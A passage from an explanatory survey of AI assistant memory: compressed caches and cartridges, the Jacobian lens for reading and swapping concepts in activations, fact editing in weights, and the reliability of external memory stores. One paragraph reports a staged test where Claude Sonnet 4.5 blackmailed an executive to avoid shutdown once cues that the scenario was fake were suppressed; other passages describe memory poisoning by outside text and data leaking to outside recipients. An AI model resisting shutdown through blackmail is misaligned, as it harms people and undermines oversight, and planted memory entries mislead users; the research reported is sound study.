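On several tests with long documents, cartridges matched the accuracy of the full text with 38.6 times less memory, and the server could produce 26.4 times as much output. In a translation test, the method also let a model with a window of 128,000 tokens use 484,000 tokens of material. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents. As with a store of facts, training a cartridge takes computation up front, so the method makes sense only for documents that people will ask about many times.

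A cartridge can also interfere with questions unrelated to its document. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small Qwen and Gemma models. If someone asks about Saturn while an unrelated cartridge is loaded, the model may claim that the answer comes from the stored document, or invent a quotation from it. The models also did worse on general knowledge and on following instructions. Cartridges interfered more than the full document did. Methods that keep some of the original entries interfered less than cartridges but preserved less of the document.

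The interference probably arises because the cartridge is trained only on questions about its document. Laguna and colleagues found that making 5% of the training material general removed much of the interference, with little or no loss in performance on the document. They also tried a separate program that loads the cartridge only when a question resembles the training questions. It chose correctly more than 90% of the time for both relevant and irrelevant questions.

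How well written summaries compare with a compressed cache depends on how the cache is compressed. *Still* (2026) tested several methods with multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Summaries often did better than methods that select cache entries by simple rules, but they were slow to produce and lost details before the model saw the question. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* found that summaries quickly became inadequate for tasks that require reasoning across a long text, but acknowledges that they may be good enough if the model can search the original.

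Compressing a cache also helps much less on disk than on a graphics chip. Shrinking the 33 GB cache for a 100,000-token text by a factor of 38.6 would still leave about 850 MB, nearly 2,000 times the size of the text.

### A comparison on equal terms

Existing tests that compare notes with full history don't include compressed caches, and the tests of cartridges use fixed documents, such as research papers and patient records. A fair comparison would give every kind of memory the same model, the same amount of space and the same changing facts.

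"The same amount of space" can refer to space on the chip or on disk. In Llama-3-70B, a summary of 1,000 tokens and a compressed cache with 1,000 positions take up the same space on the chip while the model answers, and require the same amount of computation for attention. On disk, the summary needs about 4.5 kilobytes and the cache 328 megabytes. Laguna and colleagues match the length of their summaries to that of their compressed caches. An experimenter could do the same and separately report the disk space and the computation needed to build each memory.

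The conversations could come from a program like Fan and colleagues', but run to 100,000 tokens over 20 sessions. After each session, the system would have to update its memory without knowing what the questions will be. With a limit of 3,000 positions, the experiment could compare:

| Memory | What the model can read when the question comes |
|---|---|
| Full history | The whole conversation, with no limit, for reference |
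| Search | 3,000 tokens of passages from the transcript |
| Notes | 3,000 tokens of notes that the model wrote after the sessions |
| Notes with their original cache | The same notes, with the keys and values computed while the conversation was in view |
| Compressed cache | 3,000 positions, selected or trained |

Each version of the model would need training with its own kind of memory, so that none has to work with unfamiliar activations. All versions should be allowed to write the same number of words before answering, since this made a large difference in Fan and colleagues' tests. Some questions should be unrelated to the user, to detect whether memories of the user interfere with other answers.

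The two versions with notes differ only in their activations. If the version with the original cache still led by a wide margin after this training, its activations would be preserving information that notes of the same length lose. If the lead disappeared when the plain notes were allowed 6,000 tokens, a developer could get the same benefit by writing longer notes, which take up far less disk space than saved activations.

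The work of updating each kind of memory could still reverse the ranking. When the user moves to Oslo, a store needs one new entry, but a cartridge needs further training. A compressed cache that gave the most accurate answers could therefore be the best choice for a reference manual but need too much retraining to be practical for a person whose circumstances change every month.

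## Reading and changing what a model holds

Besides accuracy and cost, another reason to keep an external store is that it lets a user see and correct what an assistant has recorded about her. If people could do this with activations or weights, they wouldn't need a separate store for that purpose. Researchers can already describe in words some of what a model is computing, replace one concept with another, and change individual facts in its weights. But they can't yet reliably list everything a model holds about a person, or change one item without affecting others.

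### How the Jacobian lens names a direction

Most tools for inspecting activations depend on a person to decide what to look for or to interpret what comes out. A probe that detects Spanish text needs labelled examples in Spanish and other languages. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to break activations into a large set of recurring patterns, can find patterns nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to work out what each one means.

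Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic avoid both steps with the *Jacobian lens*, which they introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method finds directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later, and names each direction after its word. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on a text. For one layer and one position, they calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual vector would change each number in the final layer's vectors, at that position and all later ones. Such a table of rates is a *Jacobian*.
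2. They average these tables over positions and over a thousand texts, which gives one matrix J per layer.
3. To score the tokens, a model multiplies its final vector by a matrix with one row per token. The researchers combine the row for "spider" with J and get a direction at the earlier layer, which they label "spider".

In symbols:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

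v_spider = Jᵀ u_spider

Here h(t) is the residual vector at position t in the chosen layer, and u_spider is the row for "spider". According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), v_spider is the direction in which a small step raises the average score of "spider" fastest.

Averaging separates a change's general effect from effects that depend on the particular text. For example, a small change to the first number in the vector might raise the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. The same change to the second number might raise the score by 2 in one text and lower it by 2 in the other. The averages are 2 and 0, so the "spider" direction uses only the first number. The second number affects the score in both texts, but whether it raises or lowers the score depends on what else the text contains.

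To read an activation with the Jacobian lens, the researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's usual last step and list the tokens with the highest scores. An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J and treats every layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the two on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared only after layer 26 with the logit lens.

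A vocabulary has more tokens than a residual vector has numbers, so an unrestricted mixture of the named directions could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at once, usually no more than 25, and none with a negative weight. They call the set of all such mixtures the *J-space*. It isn't a separate part of the network. Any activation has a J-space part, which is the closest vector in that set, and a remainder.

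### Replacing a spider with an ant

A list of plausible words doesn't show that the model uses them. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two named directions in an activation and leave everything else alone:

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V contains the two directions, and the matrix V⁺ measures how much of each is present in h. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" afterwards.

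One prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. After the swap, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

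To check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first computes the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. Without using the lens, they derived a vector for each concept by averaging activations on suitable prompts, then split it into its J-space part and the remainder. In the first test below, the model picked an item from a category and named it, and a swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most probable answers. In the second, a swap succeeded if the model gave the answer that followed from the new middle step.

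| What the researchers swapped | Naming the chosen item | Using a middle step |
|---|---|---|
| The named directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its old value | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance in the first test and 10 to 15% in the second. Most of what the model computes about a concept is therefore outside the J-space, but editing what is outside has little effect on these tasks unless later layers carry the change into the J-space.

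One edit can change several answers. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 (40%) gave the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts the lens had detected only weakly before the swap, and number words did worst.

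Some uses of a fact seem to bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who checked only the first two answers would wrongly conclude that the swap had removed Spanish from the model's activations, when it had changed only one of the ways the activations represent the language.

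### What the J-space can hold

Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 named directions are active at one position in the middle layers. They counted by adding directions until the next one described the activation no better than a random direction would. Together, these directions account for less than 10% of the activation's variance.

These 25 directions don't correspond to 25 separate facts. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the lens found only about six of the words read so far at any comma across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, the lens soon found nearly all 80, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering each word. When the list switched from animals to colours, the lens stopped finding the animal words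 within a few words.

The entries for the animals were still in the KV cache, and attention could retrieve them if a later question required one. The lens finds what the model is using or about to use at a position, which is much less than what the model could still look up. Somebody who inspected only the last position of a long conversation might find nothing about the user's employer, although the model could name the employer if asked.

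The researchers also removed the ten most active named directions at every position in a band of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to write. About 25 directions are typically active, so this removed fewer than half of them at a time, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls it "deleting the J-space entirely". With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost as good as before.

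On school mathematics problems, removing the directions lowered the model's score sharply when it had to answer immediately, but much less when it could write out its reasoning first. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

Suppression can also reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The lens detected "fake" and "fictional" early in the text. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 ordinary runs, but in 13 of another 180 when researchers suppressed words of this kind. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The suppression may have removed an unspoken judgement that the scenario was fake. Or it may only have made the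 model less likely to write words such as "test", which could also change its behaviour because what it writes in its reasoning affects what it does next.

### Critics and replications

The J-space is inspired by *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can use. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, compare it with the J-space in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) and call the finding a landmark. But they suspect the figure of 25 is too high, because several of the words often describe the same thing. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items.

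They also point out that the model has no lasting memory of events. At their suggestion, the Anthropic team tested sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as one that starts with "violin" and ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps carry information across a text, in addition to its role in reasoning at one position.

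Patrick Butlin and three other researchers question the global workspace comparison in one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A language model may consist of many overlapping circuits instead of separate specialised systems, so it isn't clear what it would mean to share information with all of them. If someone corrects a fact in the J-space, a circuit that doesn't use the J-space can continue to act on the old value.

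In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He and two junior researchers reproduced the results on translation and on recognising misspelled words. Swapping the item the model had chosen from a category had a weak effect in the expected direction. Their tests on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may have been because of mistakes in their setup or because the model was weaker.

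The replication was least clear on questions with an unstated middle step, which are the most important ones for editing facts. Swapping the middle step did change Qwen's answers, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a "capital city" direction, then replacing the France vector also replaces part of the Paris vector, so the swap can change the answer without the model using a middle step. This explanation fits the Claude results less well, because the two kinds of swap worked at different depths in Claude.

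Nanda accepts that models have some such working memory and expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, but less so for confirming them. He also expects many false positives. The method does at least take little computing to try. His team built a lens from 25 short texts, and for a model with 397 billion weights, four texts took about an hour on eight graphics chips. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a public demonstration, shows "spiders" as the top entry when a Qwen model answers the question about legs, and covers ten other open models. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a J-space like the one they found.

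### What the lens leaves out

The lens has one direction for each token, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and many people's names would appear as fragments. Gurnee and colleagues have tried extending the method to phrases but expect that others can improve on their attempts.

The lens doesn't show how the words belong together, which is an even bigger problem for personal data. If a text says that Dana works for Intel and Omar works for Samsung, the lens might list all four names, but the list would be the same if the two had swapped employers. The binding labels that connect Bob with Thailand carry this information, and a list of words leaves them out.

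The lens leaves other parts of the activations unread. In roughly the first third of the layers, it produces mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain no such content or the lens fails to find it. Even in the middle layers, some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. Routine processing can also use information that never enters the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of even length, it ended its lines at about the right place, but the lens found no trace of the character count. The number did appear when the model was asked for the count.

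Reading everything would also take a long time. Gurnee and colleagues inspect 25 layers, so a text of 100,000 tokens produces 2.5 million lists. At 25 words per list, that is 62.5 million words. A program could search these lists for "Intel", but a user who wants to know what an assistant has inferred about her may not know which words to search for.

### Editing a fact in the weights

A change to a model's weights lasts until someone changes them again, whereas a swap in the activations lasts only while software applies it. Gurnee and colleagues changed the contents of Haiku 4.5's J-space by training the model to reflect on honesty whenever someone interrupted its work with a question. In tests without interruptions, its dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the J-space. When the researchers suppressed those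 words, the score rose to 0.22. The training changed a general tendency, so the result doesn't show that training can correct one fact about one person.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, the best-known method for changing one fact, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first tried to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They disturbed the vectors for the name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The activations that had the largest effect were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

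ROME treats a matrix W in the feed-forward part of one such layer as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k* represents the subject, here the Space Needle. The editor searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that k* produces v*:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C records how keys vary in ordinary text, so that the edit interferes less with common ones. Multiplying both sides by k* gives W_new k* = v*, which is the intended change. For any other key k, the output changes by:

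(v* − Wk*) × overlap, where overlap = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

If two subjects' keys have an overlap of 0.3, editing one subject applies 30% of the change to the other, while an overlap of zero leaves the other unchanged. Editing one person's employer could therefore alter what the model holds about people with similar keys, such as colleagues or people with similar names.

In tests on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the edited model always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the edited sentence, and did so on 96.4% of rewordings. On related subjects that the edit should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. These results seemed to show that researchers could find a fact in the weights and replace it.

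### Finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For many facts, they measured how strongly Meng and colleagues' tracing method pointed to each layer of the model GPT-J, and how well an edit in that layer worked. The two measures were almost unrelated. Some layers were better for editing than others, but tracing a particular fact didn't help choose among them.

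This is possible because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. If layer 6 contributes the old employer, an edit in layer 3 or layer 10 can add enough of the new one to outweigh it. The weights that contributed the old employer may be unchanged, so a correct answer after an edit doesn't prove that the old fact is gone.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) looked for such remains. They used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from models including GPT-J, then tried to recover them by rewording the question or by reading the intermediate layers with the logit lens. With a limited number of guesses, they recovered a supposedly deleted fact 38% of the time.

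An edit may also have the opposite problem and fail to change related facts. If Dana Wolff leaves Intel for Samsung, the model should also change its answer about the country where her employer has its headquarters. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences *ripple effects*. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, they tested 5,000 edits and found that editing methods often changed the fact itself but not what follows from it. They got the best results by leaving the weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt, which is how an external store normally supplies information.

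### Edits under realistic conditions

Many early tests also made editing look more successful than it would be in use. If the new answer is "Samsung Electronics", for example, a common testing method gives the edited model "Samsung" before it predicts the second word, even if the model would have started with "Intel". The method also stops the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any contradiction in the next sentence.

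Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edited models by having them write their own answers to ordinary questions. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The researchers also made edits one after another in the same model, as a company would need to do to keep up with changing facts, and the methods they tested failed badly by 1,000 edits.

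A thousand corrections is very few for an assistant with millions of users. A company could collect corrections and retrain the model occasionally, but a user who corrected the name of her employer today would have to wait for the next version. Better editing methods may raise these limits, but a model usually serves many people from one set of weights, so an edit for one user changes the model for everyone.

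### Changing Dana Wolff's employer

Suppose Dana Wolff is a chip designer well known enough to appear in a model's training data. The model has learned that she works for Intel, and an assistant's external store contains the same fact. If she moves to Samsung, an engineer could try to update her employer in the model's activations, its weights or the store.

To alter the activations, the engineer exchanges the directions for "Intel" and "Samsung" in the middle layers while the model processes a question about Dana. Both names must be single tokens for the basic lens to work. If the test questions with an unstated middle step are a fair guide, Sonnet 4.5 would name the country of her new employer about 70% of the time. But the swap isn't specific to Dana, so if the same conversation mentions Intel's processors, the model may attribute them to Samsung. The engineer could limit the swap to positions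 where the text is about her, but would first have to find them. The model answers "Intel" again once the software stops applying the swap.

To edit the weights, the engineer uses ROME to connect Dana's key with a value for Samsung. The software can then run normally, and the change lasts from one session to the next. However, the edit may also change the model's answers about people with similar keys, and when asked which country Dana works in, the model may still give the answer for Intel. The edit also doesn't distinguish past from present, so the model may name Samsung as her former employer as well as her current one, even though her former employer is Intel.

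When a person leaves Intel for Samsung, someone can update the external store by replacing "Intel" with "Samsung", or by adding a new dated entry to preserve her work history. Neither edit changes the other entries, even those the move has made wrong, such as a note that she commutes to Intel's offices.

| | Altering activations | Editing weights | Rewriting the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Someone who runs the model and has built a lens for it | Someone with the weights and an editing program | Anyone with permission to change the store |
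| How long it lasts | While software applies the swap | Until someone trains or replaces the model | Until someone changes the entry |
| What else changes | Other statements about either company | Facts with overlapping keys, for every user | No other entry, though some may now be out of date |
| How to look for the old value | Search the activations with the lens and probes | Ask many questions and inspect every layer | Search the entries, history and saved transcripts |

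A program can search all the text in a store and show that the old value, "Intel", no longer occurs in any entry about Dana, although the search could miss a description such as "her employer in Santa Clara". Nobody has a list of all the forms in which the old value might survive in activations or weights, so a failed search there shows only that the methods used didn't find it.

Rewriting the store entry also leaves the weights unchanged. They still connect Dana with Intel, so the model may follow either the new entry or its training. This conflict doesn't arise for a private person who appears nowhere in the training data, and most entries in an assistant's store are about private people.

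### A test with a blind inspector

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew what the model had read or which fact they wanted to change. A user who asks what an assistant holds about her lacks that information. A fair test would give the inspector no more information than the user has.

1. The experimenters invent several hundred people, with ten facts about each. They give the facts to three copies of a model. The first reads them as text, after which the software deletes the text and saves only the cache. The second learns them through training, and the third has them in a store.
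2. An inspector who has never seen the facts gets a person's name and an hour to list everything the system holds about that person. For the first two systems, the inspector can use lenses, probes and any other tool on the activations or weights, but can't simply ask the model. The score counts both missing facts and invented ones.
3. The inspector changes the person's employer. The software saves the system, shuts it down and starts it again.
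4. The experimenters ask for the new employer in many different wordings, along with questions about what follows from the change. They also ask about other employees of the old company and about unrelated subjects, to detect side effects.
5. A second inspector tries to recover the old employer with a limited number of guesses. The same inspector also examines a copy that never contained it, which shows how often guessing alone succeeds.

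The software has to delete the text in the first system, or it could rebuild the cache from that text and bring back the old employer. It also has to delete the old value from the store's history, or the second inspector could find it there.

If the system with only activations or only weights matched the store on every measure, people would no longer need a separate store to see and correct what a model holds. If it matched the store only when the experimenters told the inspector which fact to look for, the tools could check whether a model holds a suspected fact, but they couldn't answer a user who asks what the assistant knows about her. If the inspector could list the facts but not change them cleanly, a company could use the tools to check a model for leftover personal data and keep the facts it expects to change in a store.

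## Does editing a store change what the model does?

Suppose a user edits an assistant's notes, replacing "Lyon" with "Oslo". The edit will change the assistant's behavior only if the new entry is correct, the software retrieves it when it matters, the model relies on it, and no other copy of the fact, whether in another entry, a summary or the weights, contradicts it. If each of these four conditions held 95% of the time and failures were independent, the edit would work about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

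### Entries that were never right

Some entries are wrong from the moment the software writes them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for suggestions that the user had never acknowledged. The agents listed 86 to 100% of the suggestions they stored as confirmed information. If an assistant proposes an aisle seat and the user changes the subject, her profile may list aisle seats as her preference. When a proposal applied only to a certain situation, OpenJarvis kept that limit in the stored version in just 4 to 11% of cases.

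Repeated rewriting adds further errors. According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), models that keep condensing their experience into general lessons don't reliably produce stable ones. Agents that could choose to keep, delete or condense their records mostly kept the originals, and did better than agents that had to condense them.

Other people can also cause false entries. An assistant reads emails, web pages and documents that its user didn't write, and if the software saves a false claim from one of them, the claim can affect answers long afterward. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) found that altered entries can significantly change a model's answers even when the question contains nothing misleading.

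In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured how outside text affects what commercial assistants store. Simulated users who only wanted help with the task at hand pasted in text of a kind that made storage more likely. Copilot stored 25% more personal details than after ordinary conversations, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. These details belonged to the simulated users, so the figures measure how easily outside text affects storage, not how often an attacker succeeds in planting a falsehood. The researchers also report that, in a separate demonstration where Gemini could send email, 31.9% of the personal information they tested for leaked to outside recipients.

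One defence is to test an entry before using it. In *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the software tries each candidate entry on three short tasks and accepts it only if most of them go well. In a simulation of changing user preferences, this raised the success rate of a simple memory from 0.686 to 0.863. The method suits entries that the software can test by trial, such as which program opens a file, but not facts such as where a user lives.

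Another defence is to accept only entries that agree with most of the existing ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) shows that once most of a store is false, this rule admits more falsehoods and rejects corrections. In the paper's experiment, the rule made every model worse.

### Old facts that stay in use

An entry can also be correct when the software writes it and become false later. Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent that had to pick the right tool for each task. A hidden rule determined which tool worked, and partway through the run the rule reversed. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded during the reversal, over 50 runs:

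| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| Keeps every entry in use (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Replaces an entry when a new success comes in | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clears the memory after it detects failures | 0.796 |
| Withdraws the contradicted entry | 0.950 |

The agent did worse with the append-only memory than with no memory because it kept following advice that no longer worked. Replacing entries didn't help in this test because the software recorded only successes, and an agent that kept choosing the wrong tool rarely had any.

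Zhou and colleagues fixed the problem by withdrawing entries. Their software files each entry under a key that identifies what it is about, and counts how often later evidence supports it (s) or contradicts it (f). It estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The software withdraws an entry when its q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. That rule alone would be slow, since an entry with ten past successes would need 25 contradictions before it was withdrawn, so a second rule withdraws an entry when its recent success rate falls below 0.34. People can still inspect withdrawn entries in an archive. When the researchers switched withdrawal off, success dropped to 0.211.

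Zhou and colleagues also give a condition, ξη > b, under which an append-only memory makes an agent worse. Here ξ is the probability that the software retrieves an outdated value, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the amount that current entries add to the success rate. For example, if the store presents an outdated value 80% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, outdated values lower the success rate by 40 percentage points, so current entries have to add more than that for the memory to help.

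The tool test used fixed programs in place of a language model, so the 0.210 is for an agent designed to trust its memory. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about changed facts, and append-only memory scored 0.583 while withdrawal scored 0.890. Replacing each old value also scored 0.890, because the test's text stated every new fact outright. In the preference simulation, the best version of the system did no better overall than having no memory. It prevented the damage from old entries, but the remaining entries gave no measurable benefit.

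A model can choose an outdated fact even when the current one is also in its prompt. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two Qwen models numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. For each of 74 questions, the model saw four statements. In one condition, these were the latest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, they were the latest fact, its outdated version and two unrelated statements.

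| Model | Latest fact only | Latest and outdated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

In all 50 new errors, the models gave the outdated answer. Retrieval didn't cause these errors, because the latest fact was always present. The models also had the information they needed to choose correctly, since the numbers showed the order of the facts and the instructions explained the numbering.

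The old facts had another advantage, however, because many were true in the real world and the updates were invented. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. Training alone didn't produce the errors, because both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when given only the update. But the old entry and the training together may have outweighed the update, and Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the two effects. A user's move from Lyon to Oslo would be a fairer test, because the model learned nothing about her in training.

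### Entries that contradict training

Some entries contradict what the model learned in training even when the store has no outdated copy. *ClashEval* (2024) measured what models did when a retrieved text contradicted their own answer and only one was right.

| Model | Followed a wrong text when its own answer was right | Followed a correct text when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
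| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

A higher number in the last column means the model is more likely to accept a corrected entry, and all five models were fairly good at this. The other column shows the risk from a mistaken or planted entry. GPT-4o accepted correct texts as often as Claude Opus did but followed wrong ones twice as often, so a model can accept corrections without accepting everything.

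These models are old, and later results depend heavily on the test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments that seem to disagree. In one, researchers only swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. In the other, the contradicting passage was fluent and coherent, and models followed it 96% of the time. A model may therefore be less likely to follow a terse database entry than a well-written paragraph with the same content.

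The same paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its training, but only 33.7% when the context contained plausible text that contradicted the right answer. So newer models can still follow false context, at least when a test is designed to mislead them.

Facts that change over time may be the hardest to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact was changeable or disputed best predicted when a text would fail to change the model's answer, ahead of how well known the subject was. Changeable facts are also the ones people most often need to edit. An assistant might still name Intel as Dana Wolff's employer after someone has corrected the store.

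After an edit, a model may also answer correctly just because it repeats whatever it retrieves. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes complying with a retrieved text from noticing a conflict and resolving it. If a model only complies, the user can reliably control its answers by editing the store, but so can anyone else who can write to it.

### Entries that count for too much

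A true entry can do harm if the model uses it where it doesn't belong. In 2026 the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun misreported a figure from *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). The newspaper said that models given users' personal information were on average 10.5 percentage points less accurate on facts, but the figure describes something else in the paper.

Sun and colleagues simulated lessons in which two small models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, played students and four larger models played teachers. For each question, a student talked to a teacher until it was satisfied, then answered from what it had learned. Students scored 10.5% lower on average when their teacher had access to a user's chat history than when it had none. This figure measures what the simulated students learned, not the accuracy of the personalised model.

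The chat history may not be the only cause of the difference. The ordinary teacher was told to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teacher was told to answer concisely and base its answer on the chat history. A short explanation could leave a student worse off whatever it was based on. Sun and colleagues also chose factual questions that resembled the user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from them. Choosing questions this way is good for finding the problem but not for estimating how often it occurs.

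The paper's direct test shows a more serious problem. On 250 factual questions chosen in this way, combinations of three models and four kinds of personalisation answered only 8.8 to 40.4% correctly. Accuracy fell further as the software supplied more history. Sun and colleagues then trained a probe to detect when the history was interfering with an answer, and removed that interference from the activations. Most combinations then scored between 75 and 86%, although their scores on questions that needed the history usually fell by a few points.

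Even accurate history entries could cause this. A person who reviewed them one by one might approve them all and still get worse answers to unrelated questions. She could delete them or switch memory off for such questions, but correcting them wouldn't help.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting an entry removes one copy of its information, but the software may already have put the same fact in a summary, a log or another note, and those copies can survive. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tests several kinds of deletion, including one that erases the original text but leaves its embedding and any summary unchanged. A user who sees the text disappear can't tell whether the embedding or a summary remains. Saved activations can also hold a copy, as the passcode experiment with Memento showed.

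Jarin and colleagues tested deletion in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with unusual personal details that an assistant was unlikely to guess. Deleting everything the products allowed greatly reduced the number of details the assistants revealed, but all five still revealed some, including some about health and self-harm. The memory that users could view contained about 20% fewer personal details than the assistants had evidently stored. Two invented people are a small sample, and outside researchers can't see why a detail survived.

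The remaining records can reveal a secret even if none of them states it. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. In one pattern, separate records connect people. For instance, a contract names a company, a filing names the company's owner, and dinner plans name the owner's spouse. Together, these records reveal who benefits from a business deal.

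To make a store forget such a secret, someone has to delete every message that states it and break every combination of other messages that implies it. If D is the set of messages that state the secret, S is any combination that implies it, and X is what gets deleted:

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

On average, eight messages supported each secret, in about 16 different combinations. Deleting the right five was always enough to break them all. The table gives the share of secrets that a model could still work out when it received all the surviving relevant records, across five memory designs and four models:

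| What the software deleted | Secrets still recoverable |
|---|---|
| Only the messages that stated the secret | 85–99% |
| Also ten more, ranked by search | 48–86% |
| Also ten more, chosen by a language model from 20 search results | 39–76% |

The assistants' own searches made deletion look more complete than it was. In one store, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the most careful deletion, the assistant's search led to the secret in 10.3% of cases, but the remaining records still revealed it in 44.3%. Asking an assistant whether it remembers something is therefore a poor test of deletion, because a different question might retrieve those records.

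Zhang and colleagues put indirect evidence of the secret into every conversation, so their figures don't measure how many real secrets leave such evidence. A pregnancy or a job search may affect dozens of ordinary messages, while a bank card number leaves little evidence in other messages.

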